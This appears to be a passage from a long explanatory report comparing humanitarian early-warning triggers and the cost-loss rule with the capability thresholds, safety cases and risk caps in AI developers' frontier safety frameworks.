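The table compares the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, where the three developers' frameworks overlap most. The Anthropic rows come from version 3.4 of the company's policy (July 2026), and the OpenAI rows come from version 2 of its framework (April 2025). The Google DeepMind row comes from Karnofsky's 2024 description of the company's first framework.

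| Capability | Test | Safeguards then due | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, known weapons:** significant help for people with basic technical training | No deciding test named in advance | At least the protections introduced in 2025, including classifiers, access controls and security | A company plan that does not depend on competitors; no guarantee against every attacker |
| **Anthropic, new weapons:** can replace the rare experts needed to develop one | No deciding test named in advance | Similar protections over more uses; advice to policymakers on the likeliest threats | A company plan; much stronger security is only a recommendation to the industry |
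| **OpenAI, High:** meaningful help for beginners in creating known threats | Automated tests with preset scores, then deeper studies if needed | Security controls, and protection against misuse before outside release | Required, but company leaders decide whether the safeguards are enough |
| **OpenAI, Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Same method as for High | Not yet specified in the 2025 framework | Development halts until OpenAI has specified them |
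| **Google DeepMind, 2024:** significant help for non-experts in developing known biological threats | Early-warning tests | Security and deployment measures, chosen case by case | The company pauses, or takes other steps such as more precise tests |

DeepMind has since revised its framework, and by September 2025 it also required a safety case before the external release of a model that had reached a threshold. A safety case, which is also used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

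Anthropic says openly that AI is developing too fast for it to specify which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its thresholds are therefore defined in words rather than measurements, and two careful people could look at the same model and disagree about whether its help was "significant". On the Jamuna, they could disagree about whether the forecast was right, but they would agree on whether it had passed the trigger level.

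OpenAI's preset scores are more like a true trigger, although reaching one starts a review rather than a response. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

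The "then" part for the Critical level was the strictest but also the least complete. It called for a halt until OpenAI had worked out what safeguards to use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching that level. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some revision is sensible in a field this new, but a company is less bound by a promise it can rewrite every few months. By comparison, a full Red Cross protocol stays in force for five years.

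Both companies are also moving towards safety cases, in which a developer has to show why carrying on is safe. This partly reverses the burden of proof, because a trigger lets the developer carry on until a test gives warning. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any advanced model continues reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which it learns from rewards. Safety cases would help where tests are weak, but someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may judge this very differently.

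### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold sets how much danger is too much, such as a limit on how far a model may raise the yearly probability of an attack that kills thousands. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled, because the harm is what people want to prevent, but harder to evaluate reliably.

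An invented example shows the difference. Suppose one group tries to build a catastrophic weapon every ten years, and its chance of success is 1% without AI and 10% with a capable model. The yearly risk rises from 0.1% to 1%. If safeguards keep nine groups in ten from using the model, the yearly risk falls to about 0.2%, although the model's capability has not changed. A risk threshold can account for such safeguards, but only if someone can estimate how often people will try and how often the safeguards will fail. Karnofsky's 10% requires neither estimate because it is the chance that a person who tries will succeed, so it belongs to a capability threshold.

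Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose its capability thresholds, and then base its decisions mainly on those. The Jamuna planners did something similar when they used past flood damage and return periods to choose a water level, and then watched only the water level. They had decades of river records to help them choose it, whereas an AI developer would have to rely heavily on expert guesses.

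A training-compute threshold is simpler still because it is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. A developer can work out that number before training begins, and nobody has to interpret a biology test. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10^26, to help decide which models or developers the rules cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, depends on these legal compute thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

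Compute measures the effort put into training a model rather than the model's abilities. OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. It also applies its framework to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones, if their abilities increase unexpectedly. A compute threshold could miss both cases, and it could also flag a very large model with no dangerous skills. Compute is therefore better for deciding which models to test than for deciding which need safeguards, much as a monitoring team can use the start of the monsoon to decide when to watch the river but not when to send cash.

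### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible.

The twelve documents scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept. They also generally failed to specify which capabilities would make them pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

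METR found that eight of the twelve companies state conditions for halting development, which sounds more favourable. Both findings can be true, because a company can promise to halt if its safeguards are inadequate without saying which capability would make them inadequate. The scores are for published documents, so a company with good private practices could still score badly. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. GovAI thinks the regular risk reports introduced then make the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

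### Humanitarian steps with no AI counterpart

Like aid agencies, AI developers name a danger, choose an indicator and say who decides. But they can't set the danger level from past damage, as agencies do, and the substitutes are still weak. When Karnofsky reviewed the capabilities he had proposed in 2024, none had an in-depth public study of how likely the harm was.

Two other gaps don't come from a lack of past disasters. The Uganda Red Cross listed how many days each action would take, and would not have chosen a trigger that gave less time than that. Anthropic and OpenAI list safeguards in their frameworks without saying how long each takes to put in place, so a reader can't tell whether the safety margin is long enough. The Ugandan managers also limited how often they would accept acting in vain. Neither developer says how often it would accept putting heavy safeguards on a model that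 turned out to be harmless.

The largest gap is the hindcast, because no developer's framework contains a count of past hits, misses and false alarms for its triggers. OpenAI says it wants tests with high precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and high recall (the share of real events that the alarms catch), but its framework gives no figure for either. Hassan's count is enough to calculate both for the Jamuna readiness trigger.

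## How should false alarms and missed events be costed?

Precision and recall measure how often a trigger errs, but not how much the errors cost. Handing out soap that nobody needs costs far less than missing a flood that drowns a family's cattle, so an agency can't choose between a strict trigger and a loose one until it has costed both kinds of error. Meteorologists have had a simple rule for this since the early twentieth century.

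### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting before a flood costs *C*, whether or not the flood comes, and prevents people from suffering a loss *L* if it does. If the probability of a flood is *p*, the average loss from waiting is *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when this loss is greater than *C*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

The fraction *C*/*L* is the cost-loss ratio. If a package of aid costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage, the ratio is 0.25, and the agency should act whenever the chance of a flood is above 25%. At 30%, waiting would cost $60 on average, which is $10 more than acting. The agency will act in vain about seven times out of ten at that probability and still save money over time.

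*Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF ensemble prediction system* (Richardson, 2000) used this model to value forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) later applied a version from Murphy (1977) to humanitarian aid triggered by seasonal forecasts. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* (Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, 2020) argues that the model suits aid agencies only if it includes the harm done by acting in vain.

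The rule works only if the probabilities are right, meaning that floods follow about 30% of the forecasts that give a 30% chance. Because many real cost-loss ratios are low, the rule often means acting when the event probably won't happen. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists ratios of 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. At a ratio of 0.125, a road crew should grit when the chance of ice is only one in eight.

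Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they answer a call, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so the ratio of cost to loss is 60/600, or 0.1. The boy should call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his calls could then be false. The villagers stopped responding when about 67% were false.

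### A worked case

In an invented example, a river floods in 20 of 100 rainy seasons. Acting costs 1 unit. The agency can use a strict trigger, A, or a looser one, B.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Times the agency acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger A** | 16 | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| **Trigger B** | 18 | 2 | 30 | 48 |

The total expense is 1 unit for each time the agency acts, plus *L* for each flood that finds people unprotected.

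| Strategy | Expense if *L* = 4 | Expense if *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 28 + 16 = 44 | 28 + 80 = 108 |
| Trigger B | 48 + 8 = 56 | 48 + 40 = 88 |
| Never act | 80 | 400 |
| Always act | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect foresight | 20 | 20 |

When a missed flood costs 4 units, the strict trigger is the better choice. Trigger B, the looser one, catches two more floods, which saves 8 units, but the agency has to act 20 more times. When a missed flood costs 20 units, catching those two floods saves 40 units, and the looser trigger is the better choice. The strict trigger then does worse than acting every season, because its four misses cost 80 units.

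The cost-loss rule explains where the ranking changes. Suppose B uses the same forecast as A but a lower threshold, so it gives all of A's alarms and 20 more. Two of those 20 come before a flood, a 10% chance, so acting on them is worthwhile only if *L* is more than ten times *C*. When B gives no alarm, a flood comes in two seasons out of 52, a chance of just under 4%. If *L* is more than 26 times *C*, acting is worthwhile even in those seasons, so the agency should ignore the forecast and act every year. In that case, it would probably do better to pay for something permanent, such as raising the houses.

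### Relative economic value

Relative economic value measures how much of the possible saving a trigger achieves:

Relative economic value = (reference − trigger) / (reference − perfect)

The reference is the expense of always acting or never acting, whichever is cheaper. "Trigger" is the expense with the trigger, and "perfect" is the expense with perfect foresight. A trigger that matches perfect foresight scores 1, and one that saves nothing compared with the reference scores 0. When the score is negative, ECMWF advises users to ignore the forecast and decide based on how often the event usually happens.

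| | *L* = 4 | *L* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger A** | (80 − 44) / (80 − 20) = 0.60 | (100 − 108) / (100 − 20) = −0.10 |
| **Trigger B** | (80 − 56) / (80 − 20) = 0.40 | (100 − 88) / (100 − 20) = 0.15 |

The same forecast can therefore be valuable to one user and useless to another. Richardson tested a single yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. Forecasts that gave a probability helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a threshold to suit their own ratio.

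A trigger's apparent value also depends on what it is compared with, and Coughlan de Perez and colleagues compare it only with never acting. Leaving aside any extra cost of false alarms, a trigger passes their test if the losses it prevents exceed the total cost of the actions it starts. In the worked case with *L* = 20, trigger A passes easily, preventing losses of 320 units for 28 units of spending, yet acting every season would cost less overall. Never acting is a fair comparison for an agency whose only alternative is to wait for the disaster, but less fair for one that could afford permanent protection.

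For example, the readiness trigger on the Jamuna would have produced five alarms and three misses over 33 years. If it were the only trigger and each alarm started a complete response, it would do better than never acting when *L* was more than 2.5 times *C*, and better than acting every year when *L* was less than about 9.3 times *C*. These limits are rough because they are based on only five alarms.

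Relative economic value is also a long-run average, and an agency may not operate long enough to reach it. MacLeod and colleagues simulated an event that happens about once in five years, with a $200 action that prevents a $1,000 loss. Their forecast caught 80% of events and 40% of its alarms were false, which is close to trigger A. In about a quarter of the simulations, the agency had spent more after one year than if it had never acted. It took around 20 yearly forecasts before 95% of the simulations showed a saving.

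The wait depends heavily on how good the forecast is. For Kenya's October–December rains, which are fairly predictable, an agency would need about ten yearly forecasts to be that confident, but for the March–May rains it would need at least 50. A two-year pilot like the one on the Jamuna could easily look like a success or a waste of money just by luck.

### What the simple rule leaves out

False alarms can cost more than the action itself, because staff may have to undo their preparations and the agency's reputation may suffer. If this extra cost is *D*, the agency should act only when *p* is above (*C* + *D*) / (*L* + *D*). With *C* = 1, *L* = 4 and *D* = 1, the required probability rises from 25% to 40%. In the worked case, the total cost of trigger A rises from 44 to 56, and that of trigger B from 56 to 86, which is more than the cost of never acting. If staff can recover and reuse most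 of the supplies after a false alarm, *D* is negative and the agency should act at a lower probability.

A limited fund can reverse the choice again. Suppose the agency can pay for only 30 actions in the 100 seasons. Trigger A calls for only 28, so the limit doesn't affect it. Trigger B, the looser one, would use up the money after 30 of its 48 alarms. If its hits were spread evenly across those 48 alarms, it would on average catch 11.25 floods and miss 8.75. With *L* = 20, the total cost would be 205 units, compared with 108 for trigger A.

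Coughlan de Perez and colleagues suggest dividing a limited fund among forecast levels in proportion to the chance of disaster at each level. If a level's share is too small to pay for any useful action, planners drop that level and divide the money again. Planners could also spend cautiously early in the funding period and more freely towards the end.

Early action usually prevents only part of the harm, so *L* has to be the avoidable loss. Suppose a flood destroys 20 units of property and early action would save 4 of them. *L* is then 4, because the other 16 are lost whatever the agency does. An agency that set *L* at 20 would pick trigger B when A was better. Avoidable loss shrinks if the agency waits for a better forecast and then has time only for less effective steps. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* examines this dilemma.

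The value of *L* also depends on whose losses count. Donors pay for the action, but families along the river bear most of the damage. A donor that counts only the relief money it will save later gets a smaller *L*, and therefore a stricter trigger, than one that counts what the families lose. Averages can hide ruinous losses. A fund with plans in many countries can absorb a bad year, but a family with one cow can't, and would reasonably want help at a lower probability than *C*/*L*. Richardson shows that the rule can allow for this if people rate how much each outcome matters to them instead of pricing it in money.

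An agency may also have a goal other than minimizing expense. Lopez and colleagues compare a trigger that is as cost-effective as possible with one that is good enough at avoiding losses. In the worked case, an agency that insisted on missing no more than two floods in 20 would choose trigger B, whatever *L* is. Lopez and colleagues also want planners to check that a threshold still works under every plausible set of costs and losses. For instance, trigger A remains better than trigger B if *L* could be anywhere between 4 and 9, but not if it could be 15.

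These demands may explain why humanitarian organisations had rarely applied the full method as of 2021, according to MacLeod and colleagues. The Uganda Red Cross managers instead set a limit on false alarms, accepting action in vain about half the time. If that limit applies to the least certain forecast they would act on, it implies that *L* is about twice *C*. For soap and chlorine tablets that could prevent cholera, *L* may well be much more than twice *C*, which would make the limit too strict.

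### What errors cost in AI

For AI, acting means delaying a model or giving it stronger safeguards. *C* is the cost of doing so, *L* is the harm this would prevent, and *p* is the probability of that harm.

| Error | Cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Delay while the developer builds safeguards or pauses work | The developer and its customers |
| False alarm | Lost benefits, including legitimate questions that the model refuses and research that outsiders could have done with public weights | Users and the wider public |
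| False alarm | Ground lost to less careful rivals | The developer, and everyone else if the rival's model is more dangerous |
| Miss | Deaths and economic damage from an attack that the model made possible | The victims and the wider public |
| Miss | Stolen or published weights, from which people can strip the safeguards | Anyone the new holders harm |
| Miss | A model that escapes human control, with human extinction as the worst case | Everyone, including future generations |

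Developers bear much of the cost of a false alarm but only a small part of the loss from missing a severe event. A developer that counted only its own money would therefore use a higher *C*/*L* than the public and wait for stronger evidence before acting. Aid has a similar split between donors and families, but donors don't usually profit from waiting.

Losing ground to rivals is the hardest harm on the list to assign, because both false alarms and missed events can cause it. Karnofsky, who discloses a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, accepts that careful developers could fall behind if others ignore the rules. He suggests an escape clause that lets a developer drop its commitments when a rival that doesn't follow them is close to building a more capable model. This limits the harm from a false alarm, but it also removes the safeguards when competition is most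 intense. He adds that weak security can also help careless rivals get ahead, because they can steal the model. A developer can therefore lose its lead through a missed event too.

Estimating *p* requires judging both whether a model has a dangerous capability and how likely that capability is to lead to an attack. If tests suggest a 20% chance that a model has the capability, and such a model would have a 5% chance of leading to an attack within a year, *p* is 1%. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that developers seemed to ask mainly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may not get access to the model and society may improve its defences.

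### What estimates exist

Most published figures for AI losses, such as those in Karnofsky's criteria and OpenAI's definition of severe harm, are cut-offs for deciding which dangers to include, not predictions of what a missed event would cost.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) come closer to an estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which models a benevolent planner who weighs faster economic growth against the risk that AI takes control and humanity dies out. They conclude that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If no spending could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. The model leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the risk.

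Their account also implies that delay could be very expensive. They expect that AI able to do all human work could let output grow as fast as computing hardware, at 20–30% a year. If normal growth is 3%, a one-year delay in reaching 20% growth would leave the economy about 14% smaller at the end of that year than it could have been. This assumes that energy and other physical limits don't hold growth back, and that the AI is safe enough to deliver it.

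A planner choosing whether humanity should build such AI faces a different decision from a developer choosing whether to hold back one model for three months. For the developer, *C* would be the value of three months' use plus any ground lost to competitors, and *p* would be only the extra risk from that model. Growiec and Prettner's results support spending heavily on safety research, but they don't provide either number.

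### When the loss is almost unlimited

If *L* has no upper limit, *C*/*L* shrinks to zero and any probability above zero justifies acting. Suppose a delay costs $100 million. If a miss would cost $100 billion, the developer should delay when *p* is above 0.1%. If a miss would cost $10 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.001%, far too small for any biology test to measure. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability. If he is right and *L* has no limit, the developer should always act, whatever the test results.

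As long as a trigger sometimes misses events, a large enough loss makes always acting cheaper than using the trigger, which is then pointless. In the worked case, always acting was cheaper than even the looser trigger once a missed flood cost more than 26 times as much as acting. Improving the trigger only raises that figure.

This conclusion assumes that acting removes the risk. If a catastrophe still has probability *q* after the developer acts, acting now is worthwhile when *C* is less than (*p* − *q*) × *L*. As *L* grows, *C* stops mattering and the decision depends only on whether *q* is smaller than *p*. A pause might reduce the risk from one developer's model from 1% to 0.2%, but add 0.9% by letting a less careful rival take the lead. The total risk would rise to 1.1%, so under the rule, the developer would carry on. People can therefore use an unlimited loss to argue for or against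 a pause, depending on what they guess about rivals.

Unlimited benefits create a similar problem to unlimited losses. Growiec and Prettner find that if their model puts no ceiling on how much better life can get as people grow richer, the planner may abandon caution, because the hoped-for gains can outweigh even extinction. They regard a ceiling as more realistic, but find that even without one the planner would still pay a remarkable amount to reduce the risk. With a ceiling, extinction is an enormous but finite loss, so costs and probabilities still matter.

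### Staged measures, risk caps and ranges

One reply is to decide on each safeguard separately. Each has its own cost and prevents its own share of the harm, so each has its own cost-loss ratio. In this invented example, the total loss is 10,000 units and the developer adds the safeguards in order.

| Measure | Cost | Further loss prevented | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor users for misuse | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
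| Add stronger filters and security | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Halt the model's release | 100 | 3,000 | 3.3% |

People who disagree about whether *p* is 0.3% or 3% can still agree on the first two measures. To define the stages, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes tracking precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can have a dangerous one. These would work like a readiness trigger, though experts would first have to agree on what the smaller skills are. But staging doesn't solve the problem of unlimited losses. If the losses in the table were 1,000 times greater, the developer should halt the release at a probability as low as 0.0033%.

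A risk threshold, or cap on tolerated risk, deals with that problem more directly, because nobody has to recalculate *C*/*L* each time. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For a member of the public, the UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those two levels, one can still ask whether a further reduction is worth its cost.

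Choosing a cap still involves a judgement about *L*. If a regulator decides that a one-in-a-million risk doesn't justify a $100 million safeguard, it has in effect valued the loss at less than $100 trillion. The judgement is at least public, and people can argue about it before a company has a model waiting for release. The cap must also specify which risks it covers. If ten developers could each create a one-in-10,000 annual risk of catastrophe, the total annual risk would be about one in 1,000.

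The greater weakness is that a cap depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, and AI developers have few past incidents to base one on. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* supports starting with a small number of defined scenarios, because modeling every possible scenario is extremely hard. Developers also have a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an attack into steps and asking different assessors to estimate each one, so that no single person can easily sway the overall estimate.

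Giving a range for *p* is more honest than giving one figure. A draft of the EU's code of practice asked developers for ranges or probability distributions for when risks might arrive, according to Pistillo. A range can also help with the decision. If *C*/*L* is 1%, the developer should act if the range is 2–10% and should not if it is 0.01–0.5%. A range of 0.1–5% doesn't settle the decision. If the two ends of that range are equally likely, the average is about 2.5%, so a developer that had to decide at once should act.

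The developer could also benefit from finding out more. With *C* = 1 and *L* = 100, acting now costs 1 unit. If a perfect test could show whether *p* was 0.1% or 5%, the developer would act only at 5%, and its average cost would fall to 0.55 units. The test would therefore be worth up to 0.45 units. But if *L* were 10,000, the developer should act even at 0.1%, so the test would be worth nothing.

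## How is regret handled when nothing happens?

An agency that spends $50 to prevent $200 of flood damage can act in vain seven times out of ten and still save money over many seasons. But the official who approves the payments has to justify each season's spending separately, and in most of those seasons there will be no flood.

### Why officials fear acting in vain

*Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) drew on interviews with 30 people from donors, aid agencies and early-warning services. Donor officials mainly feared that the crisis wouldn't come and others would judge the money wasted. They knew that money could also arrive too late, but they gave that risk less weight. Anyone can trace a wasted payment to the person who approved it, while preventing a crisis brings small, vague rewards.

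Waiting leaves less evidence than acting. One interviewee complained that agencies kept no paper trail, so nobody could tell who had failed to decide, or whether anyone had decided at all. At one agency, staff were slow to raise the alarm before the 2011 crisis in the Horn of Africa because they thought a response would push them over budget. They had misunderstood the funding rules, but they also felt more accountable for the budget than for the response.

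Suppose an official expects four times as much blame for wasting money as for paying late. If the official considers only blame, they should wait until the probability of a flood is at least 80%, which makes a flood at least four times as likely as no flood. But the right threshold for the $50 package is 25%. The official would therefore fail to act on forecasts between 25% and 80%, and families would bear the loss.

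Donors also dislike money that sits unused. *Finance for Early Action* (Scott 2022) found that only about 35% of the money pledged for early action in 2021 would pay for aid or insurance cover. The rest would go to training, forecasting and other groundwork. Interviewees said that a training budget is reliably spent each year, but money reserved for a trigger may never be spent and can then look wasted. Strict audit rules also made it difficult for local authorities in the Philippines to release funds until the country passed a law on anticipatory action, according to OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office.

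Some delays have causes other than fear of waste. Before the Somali famine of 2011, two warning services issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings. Bailey attributes the delayed response to donors' anti-terrorism policies, which aimed to keep aid from al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled the famine area. An agreement about false alarms would not have changed those policies. A later Chatham House report, summarised by GSDRC, a research service for aid organisations, concludes that governments must expect both a political reward for acting and a penalty for failing to act.

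### What happened after some false alarms

In December 2020, a storm called Chalane was forecast to hit Mozambique with winds of 117 kilometres an hour. The Mozambique Red Cross's plan required a forecast, three days ahead, of 120 kilometres an hour at landfall. The Red Cross and its partners decided to act anyway, because the storm was heading for an area still recovering from Cyclone Idai in 2019 and the national weather service warned that it could strengthen quickly. They trucked supplies 450 kilometres to Buzi district, where 50 volunteers helped give 1,500 households shelter and water kits and showed people how to strengthen their houses.

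Chalane did less damage than forecast. A few weeks later Cyclone Eloise threatened the same districts, and the families reinforced their houses again and used the water purification tablets. Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm ‘Chalane’* concludes that the action was worth it. Its two writers worked for the Red Cross organisations involved, and it lists what the teams delivered but not the cost. The Red Cross also tried to measure the benefit with a survey, but *Anticipatory action to manage climate risks* (Tozier de la Poterie, Castro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the data were unusable because the survey had no proper sampling procedure. The aid probably helped, but nobody can say whether it helped enough to justify the expense.

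The Bangladesh Red Crescent also had a false alarm on the Jamuna that June, about three weeks before the severe flood. Its plan provided for cash payments. In both countries, the false alarm came early in a dangerous season, when another hazard was fairly likely, and the agencies had chosen aid that would still be useful later.

The Red Cross fund limits simplified plans to 220,000 Swiss francs, which caps what a false alarm like those in Nepal and Djibouti can waste. The mistaken drought warning in southern Africa did more harm to the people who acted on it, because a farmer who plants less can't recover the lost harvest, while a family can keep an unused water kit for the next storm.

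### How aid agencies limit regret

The most common answer is to choose actions that help even if the forecast is wrong. A no-regret action is worth taking whether or not the event happens. A low-regret action wastes little if the event doesn't happen, either because it is cheap or because most of its value remains. Bailey recommends starting with no-regret steps, when the uncertainty is greatest, and moving to more expensive ones as the evidence grows. Devex's *Could we deliver aid before a disaster strikes?* reports an estimate by Maarten van Aalst, then director of the Climate Centre, that the best forecasts of major events are right about half the time. He argued that well-planned spending is not wasted even when they are wrong.

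Taken literally, though, a no-regret action doesn't need a trigger. If soap and clean water are worth giving to a poor village in any year, an agency should provide them in any year it can afford to. A forecast adds a reason to help this village now instead of another one. A false alarm therefore means losing the good that the same money would have done elsewhere, even if everyone who received the aid was better off. Some of Scott's interviewees noted that "no regrets" is less persuasive to insurers, who want to know how accurate the trigger is.

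Agencies can also agree on an acceptable rate of false alarms beforehand, as the Uganda Red Cross did when its managers accepted acting in vain about half the time. The German Red Cross argues that agreeing on funding in advance lets people weigh an occasional action in vain against a consistent failure to act early. An auditor can then check a system against the agreed rate instead of judging it by its latest result, but a proper check takes many alarms. If half of all alarms are false on average, a system that works as promised still has about a 17% chance of producing seven or more false alarms in its first ten. After so few alarms, a donor that cancelled a system for exceeding the agreed rate would often be reacting to bad luck.

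Funding rules determine who pays for that bad luck. Under CERF's rules for the Jamuna, agencies had to return only the money they had not spent on agreed preparations. But Scott describes another fund where a large donor insists on being consulted at every trigger and decides afterwards whether to reimburse the money. The fund's managers must therefore spend first and hope the donor approves, which brings back the personal risk that the trigger was supposed to remove.

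Pooling money reduces the other kind of apparent waste, funds that sit unused. Suppose ten plans each need a payout once in five years. If their triggers are independent, a shared fund that can pay for five at once will run short in fewer than one year in 100, so it can hold half as much as ten separate funds would. But a strong El Niño can trigger several plans together, so the fund needs more than that. According to Scott, the Start Network, a group of aid organisations, calculated that pooling would let it cover four times as many people with the same money.

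Stopping after the readiness stage limits the loss to the cost of preparation. In November 2024 a storm in the Philippines met the readiness trigger of the UN's plan but did not meet the action trigger in time. The storm became Typhoon Man-yi, and CERF used parts of the plan in its response afterwards, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *How OCHA’s anticipatory approach to predictable shocks is speeding up post-disaster response*. Preparation can thus be useful even when full early action never starts. Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues caution that staged triggers can't remove all uncertainty. Before Storm Chalane, for example, the Mozambique Red Cross began preparing in one province, then had to move to another.

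Agencies can also report publicly on what happened. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) says openness can reduce scepticism and increase trust in the message and the agency sending it. The account of Chalane is a good example because it reports that the storm was weaker than forecast and describes the logistical problems. Including the cost would have made it much more useful to a donor deciding whether to pay for the next activation.

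### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Officials often justify a strict trigger by saying that people stop listening after too many false alarms. This seems to have happened in Carnation, a small town in Washington State. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that after repeated false alarms, the town's mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

Tornado warnings provide better evidence, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between them. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12–29% more people and injure 14–32% more. The effect is large, but the study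 counts casualties, so it can't show whether people had ignored the warnings.

Surveys of what people did have had conflicting results. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning. A county's actual false-alarm rate helped to predict whether people had protected themselves, but not how common they thought false alarms were. This combination is odd if people consciously discount warnings. The weather service doesn't announce that a warning was false, and people disagreed about what counts as a false alarm.

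Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take warnings more seriously. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods, which Trainor and colleagues review, also mostly found that false alarms didn't make people less likely to respond.

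An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of a virtual budget and an untreated freeze cost $5,000, so the best rule was to salt when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid recommended salting at a threshold of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms.

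Students made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. Telling them the chance of freezing helped more. With the threshold at 20%, students given only the advice made the advised choice 11% more often than students given no advice, while those also told the probability made it 20% more often than students given no advice. The students were playing for small prizes, so the result is only a rough guide to how a family would behave after years of flood warnings.

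On this evidence, very frequent false alarms can probably weaken people's response, but a modest reduction may not improve it. An agency worried about trust should state the probability before it considers a stricter trigger. Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning times had effects of about the same size on casualties, so the weather service couldn't save lives by accepting more false alarms in exchange for longer warnings, or the reverse.

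Aid also differs from a tornado warning, which interrupts people's day and gives them nothing if the tornado doesn't come. A family on the Jamuna that receives $53 before a flood that never arrives has little reason to resent the forecast. Trust is more at risk when an agency asks people to evacuate or harvest early, because they then bear the losses from a false alarm.

### Minimax regret

Regret also has an exact meaning in decision theory. It is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result any available choice would have given, judged once the outcome is known. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described a rule for choosing without probabilities, now called minimax regret. The decision-maker works out the largest regret each action could lead to, then chooses the action with the smallest.

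With the $50 package and the $200 loss, the regrets are as follows.

| | Regret if a flood comes | Regret if no flood comes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| **Wait** | $150 | $0 | $150 |

If a flood comes, waiting costs $200 and acting costs $50, so the regret from waiting is $150. If no flood comes, the regret from acting is $50. Minimax regret, which picks the option with the smaller worst-case regret, therefore favours acting, however unlikely the flood is. The cost-loss rule, by contrast, favours waiting when the chance of a flood is below 25%. At 5%, waiting costs $10 on average and acting costs $50.

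The two rules can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose the package costs $120. The largest regret from acting is $120 and the largest from waiting is $80, so minimax regret favours waiting. But if the chance of a flood is 80%, waiting costs $160 on average, more than the $120 for acting, so the agency should act.

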